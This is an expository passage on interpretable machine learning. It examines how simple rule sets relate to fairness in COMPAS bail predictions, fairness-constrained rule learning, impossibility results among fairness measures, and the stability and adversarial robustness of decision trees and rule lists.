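If shorter models leave less room for fairness, simplicity may be part of the problem. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove a version of this claim. In their model, applicants belong to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group, and their true qualification q depends only on their features. Two people with the same features are equally qualified, whichever group they belong to. The disadvantaged group, however, has fewer of the features that go with high qualification. Formally, if q(x) > q(x′), then

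advantaged(x) / disadvantaged(x) > advantaged(x′) / disadvantaged(x′)

where each term counts the people in that group with those features. Simplifying means putting people with different features into one category and giving them all the category's average. A college that stops reading essays, for instance, puts everyone with the same grades together.

Suppose 100 advantaged and 100 disadvantaged students apply, and only those with both good grades and a good essay are well qualified. This applies to 72 advantaged students and 2 disadvantaged ones. Another 18 advantaged and 8 disadvantaged students have good grades but weak essays. The college has 50 places, and when it cannot tell applicants apart it draws lots. The table shows the expected result of three ways to fill the places:

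| | Well-qualified students admitted | Disadvantaged students admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Look only at grades | 37 | 5 |
| Look at grades, but first admit disadvantaged students who also have good essays | 37.3 | 5.9 |
| Look at grades and essays for everyone | 50 | 1.4 |

The middle method does better in both columns than looking only at grades. It admits the 2 disadvantaged students with good grades and good essays, then fills the other 48 places by lottery from the 98 remaining students with good grades. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple method there is a more complex one that does at least as well on both counts however many people the college admits, and strictly better on both for some number of places. They first prove this for categories defined by fixing some features, as in a decision tree. A more general version covers any method that ignores group membership,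 including a rule set's division of people into flagged and not flagged.

Their other result is that simplifying a rule can create an incentive to discriminate. When the college reads all the essays, it learns nothing more from a student's group. When it looks only at grades, 80% of advantaged students with good grades are well qualified, but only 20% of disadvantaged ones are. A college that wanted only the best students would now fill all 50 places from the advantaged group, which would give it 40 well-qualified students instead of 37 and no disadvantaged students. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite real-world evidence from a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that forbid employers to ask about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, possibly because employers who could no longer see a record guessed from race.

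The priors rule creates the same temptation. Among the people it flags, 70% in A and 63% in B reoffend. Among those it does not flag, 30% in A and 22% in B do. A judge who knew these figures and cared only about accuracy would treat members of A more harshly than members of B, whether or not the rule flagged them, even though the rule does not mention groups. More detailed records might remove the difference, as the essays do in the college example.

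The theorem about improvements has less practical force than its wording suggests. It compares a simple method with some better one, which may be hard to find and need not be the most accurate. In the college example, reading everyone's essays admits the most qualified students but the fewest disadvantaged ones. The theorem is therefore consistent with Alcarva's neural network, which was more accurate but less fair than the logistic regression. The better method in the example also treats the two groups differently, which the law often forbids for race or sex. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that institutions may openly consider other kinds of disadvantage, such as where someone lives, and that lawmakers should know what is lost under a prohibition.

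Their measure of equity, the share of places that go to the disadvantaged group, is also questionable because it doesn't account for whether the admitted students are qualified. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, counts mistakes instead. Rejecting a qualified disadvantaged applicant or accepting an unqualified advantaged one weighs at least as heavily as rejecting a qualified advantaged applicant or accepting an unqualified disadvantaged one. Agarwal also drops the assumption about how features are distributed between the groups and still finds that any simplification that ignores group membership can be made both fairer and more accurate. The proof still assumes that group membership makes no difference once the features are known, and the improved method again singles out some members of the disadvantaged group.

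### Who gets a readable decision

Some developers try to avoid the loss of accuracy from simple rules by using a hybrid model, in which rules decide some cases and a black box decides the rest. This raises a further question of fairness, because one group may get readable decisions more often than another. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, give an example trained on the COMPAS data:

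1. If there are no priors and age is at least 30, predict no reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if there are more than 5 priors and age is 24 to 30, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if there are 1 to 3 priors and age is at least 30, predict no reoffending.
4. Otherwise, use a random forest.

A 35-year-old defendant with two priors gets a decision with a reason that anyone can check. Defendants under 24 never do, because all three rules apply only to older people, so the random forest decides their cases. A reader can see this age difference in the rules, but would need data to find out whether the random forest also decides a larger share of Black defendants' cases.

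Jabbar Zare and colleagues calculated the share of each group's cases that the rules decide, and measured the gap as the difference between the highest and lowest shares. They tested four learning methods on the COMPAS data and two income and employment datasets, with groups defined by age, gender and race. For each setting they trained about 1,000 models on resampled data and kept those close to the best accuracy. In some cases the gap approached 100 percentage points, because the rules decided nearly every case in one group and the black box decided nearly every case in another. Gaps were usually largest when the rules and the black box each decided a substantial share of cases. With one of the methods, African-American defendants in the COMPAS data generally got readable decisions less often than other groups.

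Whether a person got a readable decision could also depend on which model the developer happened to choose. For some people, about half of the nearly equally accurate models used a rule and the other half used the black box.

The group gaps were easy to reduce. When Jabbar Zare and colleagues restricted two of the algorithms to models with a gap of at most five points in the training data, the gaps also shrank substantially on new cases, while accuracy and the number of rules hardly changed. The limit did not help with the arbitrary treatment of individuals. A readable decision is also not necessarily better for the person it affects, and Jabbar Zare and colleagues leave it to later studies to test whether the people affected understand the decisions better.

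## Can fairness be built into a rule set?

In the invented county, the learner picked the priors rule because its score counted mistakes without regard to whom they affected. A developer can change this by adding a limit on the gap between groups to the problem the learner solves. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (Lawless, Dash and colleagues, 2021) did this for rule sets, extending the work by Günlük and Lawless that Rules A and B come from. The gaps became much smaller, with a modest loss of accuracy. But the developer has to decide which gap to limit and between which groups, and the resulting rules may openly treat people differently by race.

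### Putting a limit on the gap

The method treats learning as an integer programme, a problem in which a solver picks whole numbers to minimise a total while respecting some constraints. Each candidate rule has a variable that is 1 if the rule set includes it and 0 otherwise. Each reoffender i has a variable ζᵢ (zeta) that is 1 if no chosen rule applies to them, so that the model misses them. The solver minimises

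(number of missed reoffenders) + (number of times a chosen rule applies to a non-reoffender)

while keeping the number of rules and conditions below a fixed limit. For equality of opportunity, it must also satisfy

|share of group a's reoffenders missed − share of group b's reoffenders missed| ≤ ε

Here ε (epsilon) is the largest gap the developer will tolerate. Equalised odds adds a similar cap for non-reoffenders.

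With ε at 0.05, equality of opportunity rules out the priors rule, which misses 30% of reoffenders in A and 60% in B. It allows the missed-court rule, which misses 40% in A and 43% in B. Equalised odds rules out both, because the missed-court rule wrongly flags 26% of non-reoffenders in A and 17% in B. If these were the only candidates and the size limit allowed just one rule, the solver would have to return the empty rule set under equalised odds. That rule set has no gap between the groups and classifies 60% of the defendants correctly. On the Taiwanese credit card data, two of the rival methods that Lawless and colleagues tested likewise predicted the more common outcome for every customer.

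A cap on the gap also needs a safeguard, because the solver could otherwise record some of A's correctly flagged reoffenders as missed. That would raise A's recorded miss rate towards B's and close the gap without changing the real predictions. Günlük and Lawless therefore added a constraint that lets ζᵢ equal 1 only if no chosen rule applies to person i.

The count of false positives is a proxy, because it counts someone who meets two rules twice. Using it makes the problem much easier to solve. With a cap of 2.5 points on the census income data, the solver took 36 seconds on average, compared with 546 for the true count, and accuracy on new cases was the same. But the proxy can hide a gap. Suppose a set has four rules, and two groups each have four non-reoffenders. In one group, each person meets a different rule, so the model wrongly flags all four. In the other, one person meets all four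 rules and the rest meet none, so it wrongly flags only one. Both groups average one rule per person, but their false positive rates are 100% and 25%. In Günlük and Lawless's experiments, the true gap never exceeded ε on the training data, but it sometimes exceeded ε slightly on new cases.

The remaining difficulty is the number of possible rules. The COMPAS data have 24 yes-or-no features in this version, which gives nearly 17 million rules, and for the census data the number has 75 digits. Lawless and colleagues use column generation, which creates rules only as they become useful. It starts with a small pool of rules and solves an easier version of the problem, in which the solver may pick fractions of rules. The solution gives each reoffender a weight, roughly the amount by which the total would fall if a new rule covered that person. A second programme then builds the rule with the best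 balance between the weights of the reoffenders it covers and the penalties for its false positives and its length. Under equalised odds, the penalty for a false positive depends on the person's group, which steers the search towards rules that would narrow the gap. The new rule is added to the pool, and the process repeats until no rule has a favourable balance or time runs out. The integer programme then picks the best subset of the pool. Unlike CORELS, which can prove that its list is the best possible, this method cannot guarantee the best result, because the best rule may never have entered the pool.

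*Rule Generation for Classification* (Lumadjeng, Röber and colleagues, 2021) avoids whole-number variables, which lets its method handle larger datasets and more than two outcomes. The method gives each rule a weight and adds fairness limits as constraints, and the paper reports a good compromise between fairness and accuracy. However, the model decides by a weighted vote, so the reason for a decision is the combined weight of all the rules that apply.

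### The COMPAS rules with and without the cap

In the journal version of their paper, Lawless, Dash and colleagues print two rule sets that they learned from the COMPAS data on Black and white defendants. Without a fairness cap, the model predicts reoffending if at least one of these rules applies:

- high COMPAS rating, and the charge is not a misdemeanour (a minor offence)
- not Black, high COMPAS rating, misdemeanour, under 45, male
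- Black, high COMPAS rating, at least 10 priors, under 45, male

With an equalised-odds cap of 5 points, the rules are:

- not Black, high COMPAS rating, under 45
- Black, high COMPAS rating, misdemeanour, under 45, male

| | No cap | Cap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new cases | 67.2% | 65.1% |
| Gap in false negative rates | 20 points | 1 point |
| Gap in false positive rates | 22 points | 3.4 points |
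| Rules plus conditions | 15 | 10 |

The uncapped set already uses race as a condition, and as written it is more lenient toward Black men charged with misdemeanours, whom it flags only if they have at least ten priors. The gaps presumably still disadvantage Black defendants, as they do under COMPAS itself, because every rule requires a high COMPAS rating and Black defendants receive one much more often.

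In the capped set, a high rating and an age under 45 are enough to flag a white defendant, but a Black defendant must also be male and charged with a misdemeanour. The model therefore flags a 30-year-old Black man with a high rating if his charge is minor but not if it is serious, which is hard to justify on criminological grounds. The misdemeanour condition was probably chosen because it exempts about the right number of Black defendants, since the cap only requires the rates to match. Günlük and Lawless take the extra conditions as a sign that the COMPAS rating predicts well for white defendants and less well for Black ones. The uncapped set weakens that interpretation, because its first rule uses the rating for everyone charged with a serious offence, whatever their race.

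The results come from a single split of the data. If the test set held a tenth of the 5,278 defendants, as in the paper's ten-fold tests, it included roughly 240 reoffenders, and the gap in false negative rates had a standard error of at least six points. That is too imprecise to distinguish a gap of 1 point from a gap of 10. The reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance, though, because the uncapped rule sets had an average gap of about 24 points over ten tests.

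### Black women who reoffend

The capped rule set never flags a Black woman, so it misses every Black woman who reoffends. Lawless and colleagues write that the uncapped set never flags a Black woman either, but the first rule in that set applies to a Black woman with a high rating and a serious charge.

The capped set still passes the test for equalised odds, because that test compares all Black defendants with all white defendants. Suppose 1,000 Black defendants reoffend, 100 of them women, and the set misses 450 people, including all the women. The overall miss rate is 45%, which may match the rate for white defendants exactly, but the rate is 100% for Black women and 39% for Black men.

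Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. Lawless and colleagues report an error rate of 30% for Black women, below the average for the test data. The model flags none of them, so every error is a reoffender it missed. Never being flagged is an advantage if flagged people go to jail and a disadvantage if they get help.

The remedy is to cap the gap between every pair of four groups: Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A solver can easily handle six pairs instead of one, but checking that the caps hold is harder because some groups are small. Black women who reoffended make up 3% of the data, or about 160 people, so a tenth of the data would contain about 16. A miss rate of 50% measured on 16 people has a standard error of more than 12 points, which is too large to show whether a 5-point cap held. Splitting the groups by age would make them smaller still.

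### The objection to rules that name race

If a white woman and a Black woman are both 30 and have the same high rating and the same charge, the capped rules flag only the white woman, and the printed reason includes her race. Lawyers call this disparate treatment, and the law forbids it in many settings. Günlük and Lawless include race as a feature on the assumption that no regulation prevents it, and they cite research showing that including it can lead to fairer results. An older method by Hardt and colleagues faces the same objection because it sets a different cut-off score for each group.

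There is a serious argument for rules that explicitly mention race. The COMPAS rating that the rules start from flags far more Black than white non-reoffenders, and a rule that applies the rating identically to everyone passes that difference on. Treating people with the same file alike is only as fair as the information in the file. The white woman in the example could reply that she did not cause the difference and should not be disadvantaged because of it.

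Günlük and Lawless note that their method also works if race is left out of the conditions and used only during training, to measure the gap. Two defendants with identical files would then always get the same prediction, which removes the most obvious form of the objection. But the solver would still have to narrow the gap, and it could do so only with permitted conditions that are more common in one group than in the other. It would be selecting proxies for race to benefit one group, and a reader of the finished rules would see no sign of this. The rules would be easier to defend in court than rules that name race, but harder to understand.

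### Why no rule set can meet every measure

Even a developer who may use race freely cannot satisfy every measure of fairness at once. The previous section gave the equation that ties them together. To see where it comes from, take a group of N people of whom a share p reoffend. The model flags pN × (1 − FNR) of the reoffenders, where FNR is the false negative rate. Let v be the share of flagged people who reoffend, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, or PPV. For every v correct flags there are 1 − v wrong ones, so the number of people wrongly flagged is

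pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − v)/v

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − FNR)

Suppose 70% of the people a model flags in each of two groups reoffend, and the model misses 40% of reoffenders in each. If half of one group and 30% of the other reoffend, the false positive rates are about 26% (1 × 0.43 × 0.6) and 11% (0.43 × 0.43 × 0.6). The 15-point difference comes entirely from the groups' different reoffending rates, and it exceeds a tolerance of 5 points.

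A developer could instead make the false positive rate 26% in both groups and leave the miss rates at 40%. In the second group, the model would flag 18% of people correctly (60% of the 30% who reoffend) and another 18% wrongly (26% of the 70% who do not). A flag would be right 70% of the time in the first group and 50% of the time in the second. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take a flag less seriously for members of the second group.

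Under any rule set that comes close to equalised odds on the COMPAS data, flagged Black defendants reoffend at a higher rate than flagged white defendants. Given ProPublica's reoffending rates of 51.4% for Black and 39.4% for white defendants, if error rates are exactly equal and 60% of flagged white defendants reoffend, about 71% of flagged Black defendants do. Someone who thinks a flag should indicate the same chance of reoffending for everybody would call this unfair to white defendants, because the model flags them on weaker evidence. It would seem fair to someone who cares most that people who don't reoffend have the same chance of being flagged, whatever their race.

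Günlük and Lawless trace this conflict between fairness measures to two results published in 2017, one by Alexandra Chouldechova and the other by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, so a better algorithm that still makes errors cannot resolve it. Recorded reoffending may differ between groups partly because policing differs. Choosing a measure is therefore a policy decision, which the developer makes by including one cap in the programme and leaving out another.

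### Searching among good models for a fair one

Lawless and colleagues limit the fairness gap and search for the most accurate rule set within that limit. Langlade and colleagues instead limit error and size, then search for the smallest and largest gaps, as the previous section described. Their solver can also prove that no model within those limits has a gap outside the range it finds.

The method applies to any type of model that can be encoded for a solver, and Langlade and colleagues also used it for decision diagrams, which are trees whose branches can rejoin. On the Taiwanese credit card data, they capped error at 1% of the way from the best model's error to the error of always predicting the more common outcome. With 500 training cases, this allowed less than one extra mistake, so every model in the set made as few mistakes as the best one. The models still differed widely in how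 often they predicted default for women and for men. Points scores with up to 15 weights ranged from predicting default 16 percentage points more often for women to predicting it 6 points more often for men. Decision diagrams ranged from 28 points more often for women to 19 points more often for men.

Equally accurate models can hide such differences because they may make the same number of mistakes about different people. Langlade and colleagues cite a proof that a model can disagree with the best one on a share of cases up to twice the best one's error rate, plus whatever extra error the developer allows. A COMPAS model that is wrong about one defendant in three could therefore have an equally accurate alternative that decides differently for two in three.

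The effect of limiting the number of weights in a score depended on the measure of fairness. On the census data, every score with fewer than 20 weights predicted a high income more often for men than for women, even with the loosest error limit. But among people who actually had high incomes, some of these short scores favoured women. For COMPAS, staying within the strictest error limit took at least 14 weights, too many for a judge to add up comfortably.

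These ranges describe the 500 cases on which the solver searched. A search for the smallest gap in a small sample will partly fit chance features of that sample, so the gap is likely to be larger on new cases. The proof that no fairer model exists is also limited to those 500 cases and to one type of model, and a company that relied on it in court could show nothing broader.

### What fairness training cannot fix

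Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, studies a more basic limit, which appears even with a single measure of fairness. Some groups are harder to predict than others. Suppose a group makes up a share s of the population, and no model can bring its error below m. Let r be everyone else's error divided by the group's error, so that r = 1 means equal treatment. Then

overall error ≥ m × (s + (1 − s) × r)

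Than's first theorem is a slightly looser version of this. If a group makes up 20% of defendants and its lowest possible error is 30%, while the lowest for everyone else is 10%, the most accurate model has an overall error of 14%. Equalizing the error rates raises the overall error to at least 30%. Because the group's error can't go below 30%, equality requires at least three times as many mistakes about the other 80%, which few people who ask for fair predictions have in mind.

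The same inequality holds when m is the lowest error that a particular type of model can reach, which matters for short rule sets. If a group's reoffending follows a pattern that takes ten rules to describe, no set of three rules will predict it well, however much data the developer has. The developer can then lower m by allowing more rules or recording features that matter for the group. Than recommends such changes over further adjustments to training.

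The limit is less relevant to the caps that Lawless and colleagues use. It concerns overall error, but a model can bring every group's false negative rate to zero by flagging everybody. Than also measures fairness by a ratio, while the caps limit a difference. Error rates of 1% and 3% would satisfy a 5-point cap, though one group's rate is three times the other's.

Another of Than's theorems deals with learning from limited data when a perfect rule exists. It shows that, for any learning method, there are cases in which the expected ratio between the two groups' errors is at least 1/4. A ratio of 1 means equality, so the bound is compatible with equal error rates and does not prove Than's claim that disparity is unavoidable. The theorem is better evidence that learning is hard without assumptions about the data than that learning is unfair.

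### What the cap costs and what the rules reveal

Capping unfairness often reduces accuracy only slightly. The capped COMPAS rules made about 21 more mistakes per 1,000 defendants than the uncapped ones. On the census data, rule sets without a cap were right in 82.5% of cases and had a gap of 7.6 points in false negative rates between men and women. In a separate experiment with a cap of 2.5 points, they were right in 81.7%. On the credit card data, the gap was only 1.3 points without a cap. The loss is larger relative to how much the rules improve on flagging nobody. Flagging nobody is right for about 55% of the COMPAS defendants, and the capped rules lost about a sixth of the uncapped rules' advantage over that baseline.

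Lawless and colleagues compared their method with three others that train fair and reasonably readable models. Theirs had the best balance of accuracy and fairness on two of the three datasets, and did best on all three when the permitted gap was below 2.5 points. On the census data, models based on logistic regression were more accurate when a larger gap was permitted. They also tried Fair CORELS, a version of CORELS with fairness limits, but could not reproduce its published performance with the public code.

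A developer can apply the same cap to a black box and report the same two numbers, a small loss of accuracy and a small gap. A judge who saw only those numbers would have no reason to suspect that the model never flagged Black women, or that a more serious charge kept a Black man from being flagged. The second line of the capped rule set shows both facts. A court that read it could reject the rules and ask the developer to rerun the search with four groups and without the misdemeanour condition.

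## How stable and robust are learned rules?

In the invented county, the priors rule made only 30 fewer errors than the missed-court rule among 2,000 people, so the county would have ended up with the other rule if its records had been slightly different. A change in how clerks record priors could make the priors rule much less accurate even if its wording stayed the same, and one typing error can reverse a person's result. Researchers study these problems as stability, distribution shift and sensitivity, respectively. They can reduce each problem, but usually lose some accuracy.

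### Why small changes in the data give different rules

The learner would switch from the priors rule to the missed-court rule if someone deleted 31 people (1.6% of the records) whom the first rule classifies correctly and the second does not. Sampling variation can also cause the switch. If priors and missed court dates are unrelated among people of the same group and outcome, the two rules disagree about roughly 750 people, and the learner would select the missed-court rule in about one fresh sample in seven.

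Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, trace instability to cases where many models with different structures predict almost equally well, so that a slight change in the data moves the learner from one to another. Trees are especially prone to this because a different first question divides people differently, which affects every later question. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019), in *SIRUS*, repeat the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that removing 2% or 3% of the training data at random can produce quite a different tree. Bertsimas and Digalakis consider a hospital that starts with few patients and retrains its model as records accumulate. A doctor who is used to one set of rules then receives another and has reason to doubt both.

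Counting the rules that two models share exaggerates the effect of a small move in a threshold. Researchers can instead apply both models to the same people and count how often the predictions agree, but two models can agree about most people for different reasons. Bertsimas and Digalakis compare the paths of two trees. If one path allows values of a feature from l to u and the other allows values from l′ to u′, their distance is

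d = Σ (|u − u′| + |l − l′|) / (2 × range of the feature) + w × [1 if the predictions differ]

where the sum runs over the numerical features and w is a weight. (Categories have a similar term.) If priors range from 0 to 40, "at least 3" and "at least 4" are 1/80, or about 0.01, apart when they predict the same outcome, while "at least 3" and "at least 20" are 17/80, or 0.21, apart. The distance between two trees is the total for the best way of pairing their paths. The measure depends on the range of a feature, not on where people fall within it. Moving a threshold from one prior to four counts as a distance of only 0.04, even if half the defendants have between one and three.

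Bertsimas and Digalakis used this distance to choose the most stable trees from a collection. On six medical problems, such as predicting thrombosis after vein surgery, this reduced predictive power by 4.6% on average and improved stability by 38%.

### SIRUS and MOSS

SIRUS, the method of Bénard and colleagues, selects rules that recur when the data change. It allows thresholds only at the deciles of each feature, which removes most near-duplicate rules. It then grows many small trees, each on a random sample of the cases, and turns every node into a candidate rule. It keeps the rules that appear in more than a set share of the trees. A rule that appears in many trees grown on different samples is unlikely to depend on a few records.

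SIRUS learned seven rules from the records of 887 Titanic passengers. Each rule gives one survival rate for people who meet it and another for everyone else, and the prediction is the average of the seven rates. One rule gives 95% for women in first or second class, but the average for a first-class woman with an expensive ticket and no parents or children aboard is 64%. Such averages can rank people well but estimate each person's chances poorly, and explaining any prediction requires all seven rules.

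Bénard and colleagues compared SIRUS with other learners on 19 public datasets. The table gives the average results. The middle column shows the share of rules that two models had in common when each learned from 90% of the cases. RuleFit takes rules from a large set of trees and gives each rule a weight.

| | Number of rules | Rules in common | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPER | 5 | 34% | 0.81 |
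| CART | 9 | 51% | 0.81 |
| Bayesian rule lists (18 datasets) | 6 | 66% | 0.81 |
| RuleFit | 23 | 32% | 0.89 |
| SIRUS | 16 | 73% | 0.87 |
| Random forest | | | 0.91 |

This was an easy test, because any two training sets shared eight ninths of their cases. Even so, RIPPER and RuleFit kept only about a third of their rules. SIRUS kept nearly three quarters, with an AUC four points below a random forest's. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) extends SIRUS to numerical outcomes and reports rule lists that are shorter and much more stable than those of other rule learners, at comparable accuracy.

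SIRUS picks rules by how often they appear and ignores how well they predict in combination. Liu and Mazumder designed MOSS to correct this. It starts with about a thousand candidate rules from a random forest, where candidate i appears in a share πᵢ of the trees. It then looks for at most k rules, each with a weight, that

minimise the squared error of their weighted sum, subject to Σ πᵢ ≥ F

where the sum covers the chosen rules. If the floor F is as high as possible, the only choice is the k most frequent rules, much as in SIRUS. Lowering F a little admits rules that are slightly less frequent but fit the data much better. MOSS solves the problem for a series of floors, and the user picks a compromise. Two commercial solvers had not finished the larger problems after four hours, while the algorithm in MOSS took seconds.

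RuleFit was the accuracy-only algorithm in Liu and Mazumder's opening example, which used data on galaxies. It explained 85% of the variation in new cases, but none of its rules appeared in all five sets. On the same data, SIRUS found the same two rules in every split and explained 74% of the variation, while MOSS found four and explained 83%. Liu and Mazumder then tested 15-rule models on about 30 datasets. On 24 of them, MOSS with a high floor was about as stable as SIRUS and explained 10% more variation. It explained 2% less variation than FIRE, the most accurate rival method, but was nearly three times as stable. All the predicted outcomes were numerical, so the results may not carry over to yes-or-no decisions such as bail. A MOSS prediction is also a weighted sum, so it is harder to work out by hand than one from Rules A and B.

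When the data change, the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one changes less than the best model itself. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. If K of n records change, any model's error changes by at most K/n, so the gap between its error and the best model's changes by at most 2K/n. A model within 2 points of the best on the old records is therefore within 5.1 points after 31 of 2,000 records change. In their experiments, they widened the allowed gap in this way, and more than 80% of the trees stayed in the set after 6% of the records changed. An agency that kept the whole set could tell whether a newly learned rule was already among its options.

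### When recording practice changes

Suppose the county begins to count police cautions as priors, and police issue more cautions where group B lives. Now 140 of B's non-reoffenders who used to have two priors have three. The priors rule flags 210 of B's 700 non-reoffenders instead of 70, so B's false positive rate rises from 10% to 30%, the same as group A's. If nobody else's count changes, the rule's accuracy falls from 72.5% to 65.5%, and the share of people flagged in B who reoffend falls from 63% to 36%. An auditor who tracked only the gap between the groups' false positive rates would see it vanish and might report an improvement.

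Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*, study changes of this kind, in which the entries themselves shift. They were thinking of surveys in public health and social work, where the wording of a question or the person asking it can alter the answers. Their method assumes an opponent who changes the data after the developer has fixed the tree π, and looks for the tree with the best result in the worst case:

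max over trees π, min over allowed changes ξ, of the number of people i with π(xᵢ + ξᵢ) = yᵢ

Here xᵢ is person i's features, yᵢ is the outcome and ξᵢ is the change to that person's entries. The opponent has a limited budget, and changing an entry by one unit uses more of it if the developer is surer that the entry is right. If the developer is 80% sure, one unit uses log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61. Justin and colleagues set the budget with a parameter between 0 and 1, where 1 allows no changes. At 0.85, the budget is −log(0.85) ≈ 0.16 per person, enough to shift one entry by one unit for about one person in ten. In the county, that is about 200 shifts, so the 140 extra priors would be within the budget.

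On 12 small public datasets, the robust trees' largest gains in accuracy over ordinary optimal trees were 12.5 percentage points in the worst of 5,000 randomly altered test sets and 4.9 points on average. The improvement was similar when the developer's certainty was somewhat wrong. On unaltered data, the settings that worked best reduced accuracy by 5 to 10 points on average. The trees also got smaller as the budget for alterations grew, because each question in a tree is another place where altered data can change the prediction. The median tree had four questions at the mildest settings and none at the strictest, where it made the same prediction for everyone.

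The method can use a different certainty for each person and feature. A developer who foresaw the change in the county could mark B's priors as less reliable, but few developers would foresee it.

Hsu and colleagues offer a guarantee that doesn't require such foresight. It applies when the mix of people changes but people with the same features still have the same chance of each outcome. Models close to the best before a small shift of this kind remain close to the best after it. However, the permitted shift is tiny. For a margin of 2 points, it is about the size of a change in one feature from 50% of people to 50.5%. The guarantee also doesn't cover the county, where people with three priors are now less likely to reoffend than before.

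Errors in the recorded outcomes can also mislead a learner. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) reports that randomly reversing 30% of the outcomes reduced RIPPER's accuracy from 98% to 70% and a decision tree's from 100% to 70%. The accuracy of a neural network that had learned in advance how to write rules fell only from 92% to 87%. RIPPER and the tree were more accurate than the network when less than about 15% of the outcomes were wrong. Errors in arrest records are a worse problem than random errors because they may follow a pattern, such as where police patrol.

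### One unit from the threshold

The CORELS list flags a 20-year-old man with no record and stops flagging him on his 21st birthday, so an error in his recorded year of birth may make his result wrong. Another of its rules applies to anyone with more than three priors, so one error in the count of priors can get anybody flagged.

Hsu and colleagues prove that rule lists in general are vulnerable in this way. Suppose no rule has more than l conditions, and rule number I is the first whose prediction differs from the top rule's. Changing at most l + I − 1 yes-or-no answers is then enough to reverse anyone's result. A person whose result differs from the top rule's prediction can be brought under that rule with at most l changes. Anyone else can be brought under rule I with at most l changes, plus one for each of the I − 1 rules above it. This total is small in the short lists that people find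 readable. But the theorem assumes an opponent who can change any answer, and some answers, such as age, are hard to falsify.

Developers can make a tree less sensitive to small changes in its inputs by choosing its thresholds differently. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with ten points on a plane. A horizontal line classifies eight of them correctly, but every point lies so close to the line that a small nudge could make all ten wrong. A vertical line classifies only seven correctly, but it still does so after any nudge of the same size. The paper's algorithm scores each possible threshold by its worst case, treating points near it as if they could fall on either side. It approximates the worst case because finding it exactly is too slow.

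The worst case is easy to compute for a finished tree. Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, count a person as an error if a permitted change to their data could lead them to an end point with the wrong prediction. Suppose the county's count of priors may be off by one. Everyone with two or three priors can then fall on either side of the threshold. If there are 300 such people and the priors rule is right about 200 of them, in the worst case its errors rise from 550 to 750 and its accuracy falls from 72.5% to 62.5%.

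Vos and Verwer built this count into a solver that can find the tree with the best worst-case performance. In practice, it could prove a tree optimal only when the tree was very small, mostly with at most two questions per case. Faster methods did nearly as well. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) introduced one of them, GROOT, whose training time grows no faster with the number of cases than an ordinary tree's. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that making trees more robust usually lowers their accuracy on unaltered data.

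The table shows Chen and colleagues' results for two medical datasets. Features run from 0 to 1, and "smallest change" is the average distance features must move to reverse a correct prediction. The ensembles add up the outputs of 4 trees for breast cancer and 20 for diabetes.

| | Breast cancer: accuracy | Breast cancer: smallest change | Diabetes: accuracy | Diabetes: smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
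| Ordinary tree | 94.2% | 0.17 | 74.7% | 0.06 |
| Hardened tree | 94.8% | 0.46 | 68.8% | 0.20 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 96.4% | 0.20 | 77.3% | 0.05 |
| Hardened ensemble | 97.8% | 0.41 | 78.6% | 0.11 |

For the ordinary diabetes tree, changing the measurements by 6% of their range was enough to reverse a typical correct prediction. Hardening the tree more than tripled the change needed, but accuracy fell by six points. The test set had only 154 people, so the true loss in accuracy could be much smaller or larger.

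### Are simple models more fragile than complex ones?

In this table, neither type of model is clearly more fragile. The ordinary ensemble withstood slightly larger input changes than the single tree for breast cancer and slightly smaller ones for diabetes. The hardened single trees withstood larger changes than the hardened ensembles but were less accurate. Hsu and colleagues describe single sparse models as fragile, but their theorem covers only rule lists and does not show that a black box would do better.

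Sometimes the data prevent any model from being robust. If a reoffender with two priors and a non-reoffender with three are otherwise identical, and each count may be off by one, no model can be certain to classify both correctly. Vos and Verwer pair up as many such people as they can, with nobody in more than one pair. Any model can be made to misclassify at least one person in each pair, so the number of pairs limits its accuracy under such changes. In a dataset on blood donors, when each feature could change by up to a tenth of its range, no model could beat always predicting the more common outcome. On some datasets, decision trees with only one or two tests per case came close to the limit for any model.

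Bertsimas and Digalakis cite a proof that sparser regression models are less stable, while Hsu and colleagues argue that sparse models are more stable, relying partly on a 2002 theorem about kernel methods, which work quite differently from rules. The SIRUS results suggest that the learning algorithm affects stability more than the number of rules does. RIPPER and Bayesian rule lists both produced about six rules, but the Bayesian lists kept twice as large a share of theirs from one sample to the next.

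### Checking and repairing a small model

A person can find the weak points of a small model. The CORELS list distinguishes three age bands, two sexes and three ranges of priors, and it flags 10 of the 18 resulting kinds of defendant. An auditor can write all 18 on one page and mark every birthday and every extra prior that changes a result. Such a complete check becomes impractical for large models. Chen and colleagues tried to find the exact smallest input change that would fool ensembles of 100 and 300 deep trees on two large datasets, but the computation ran out of time.

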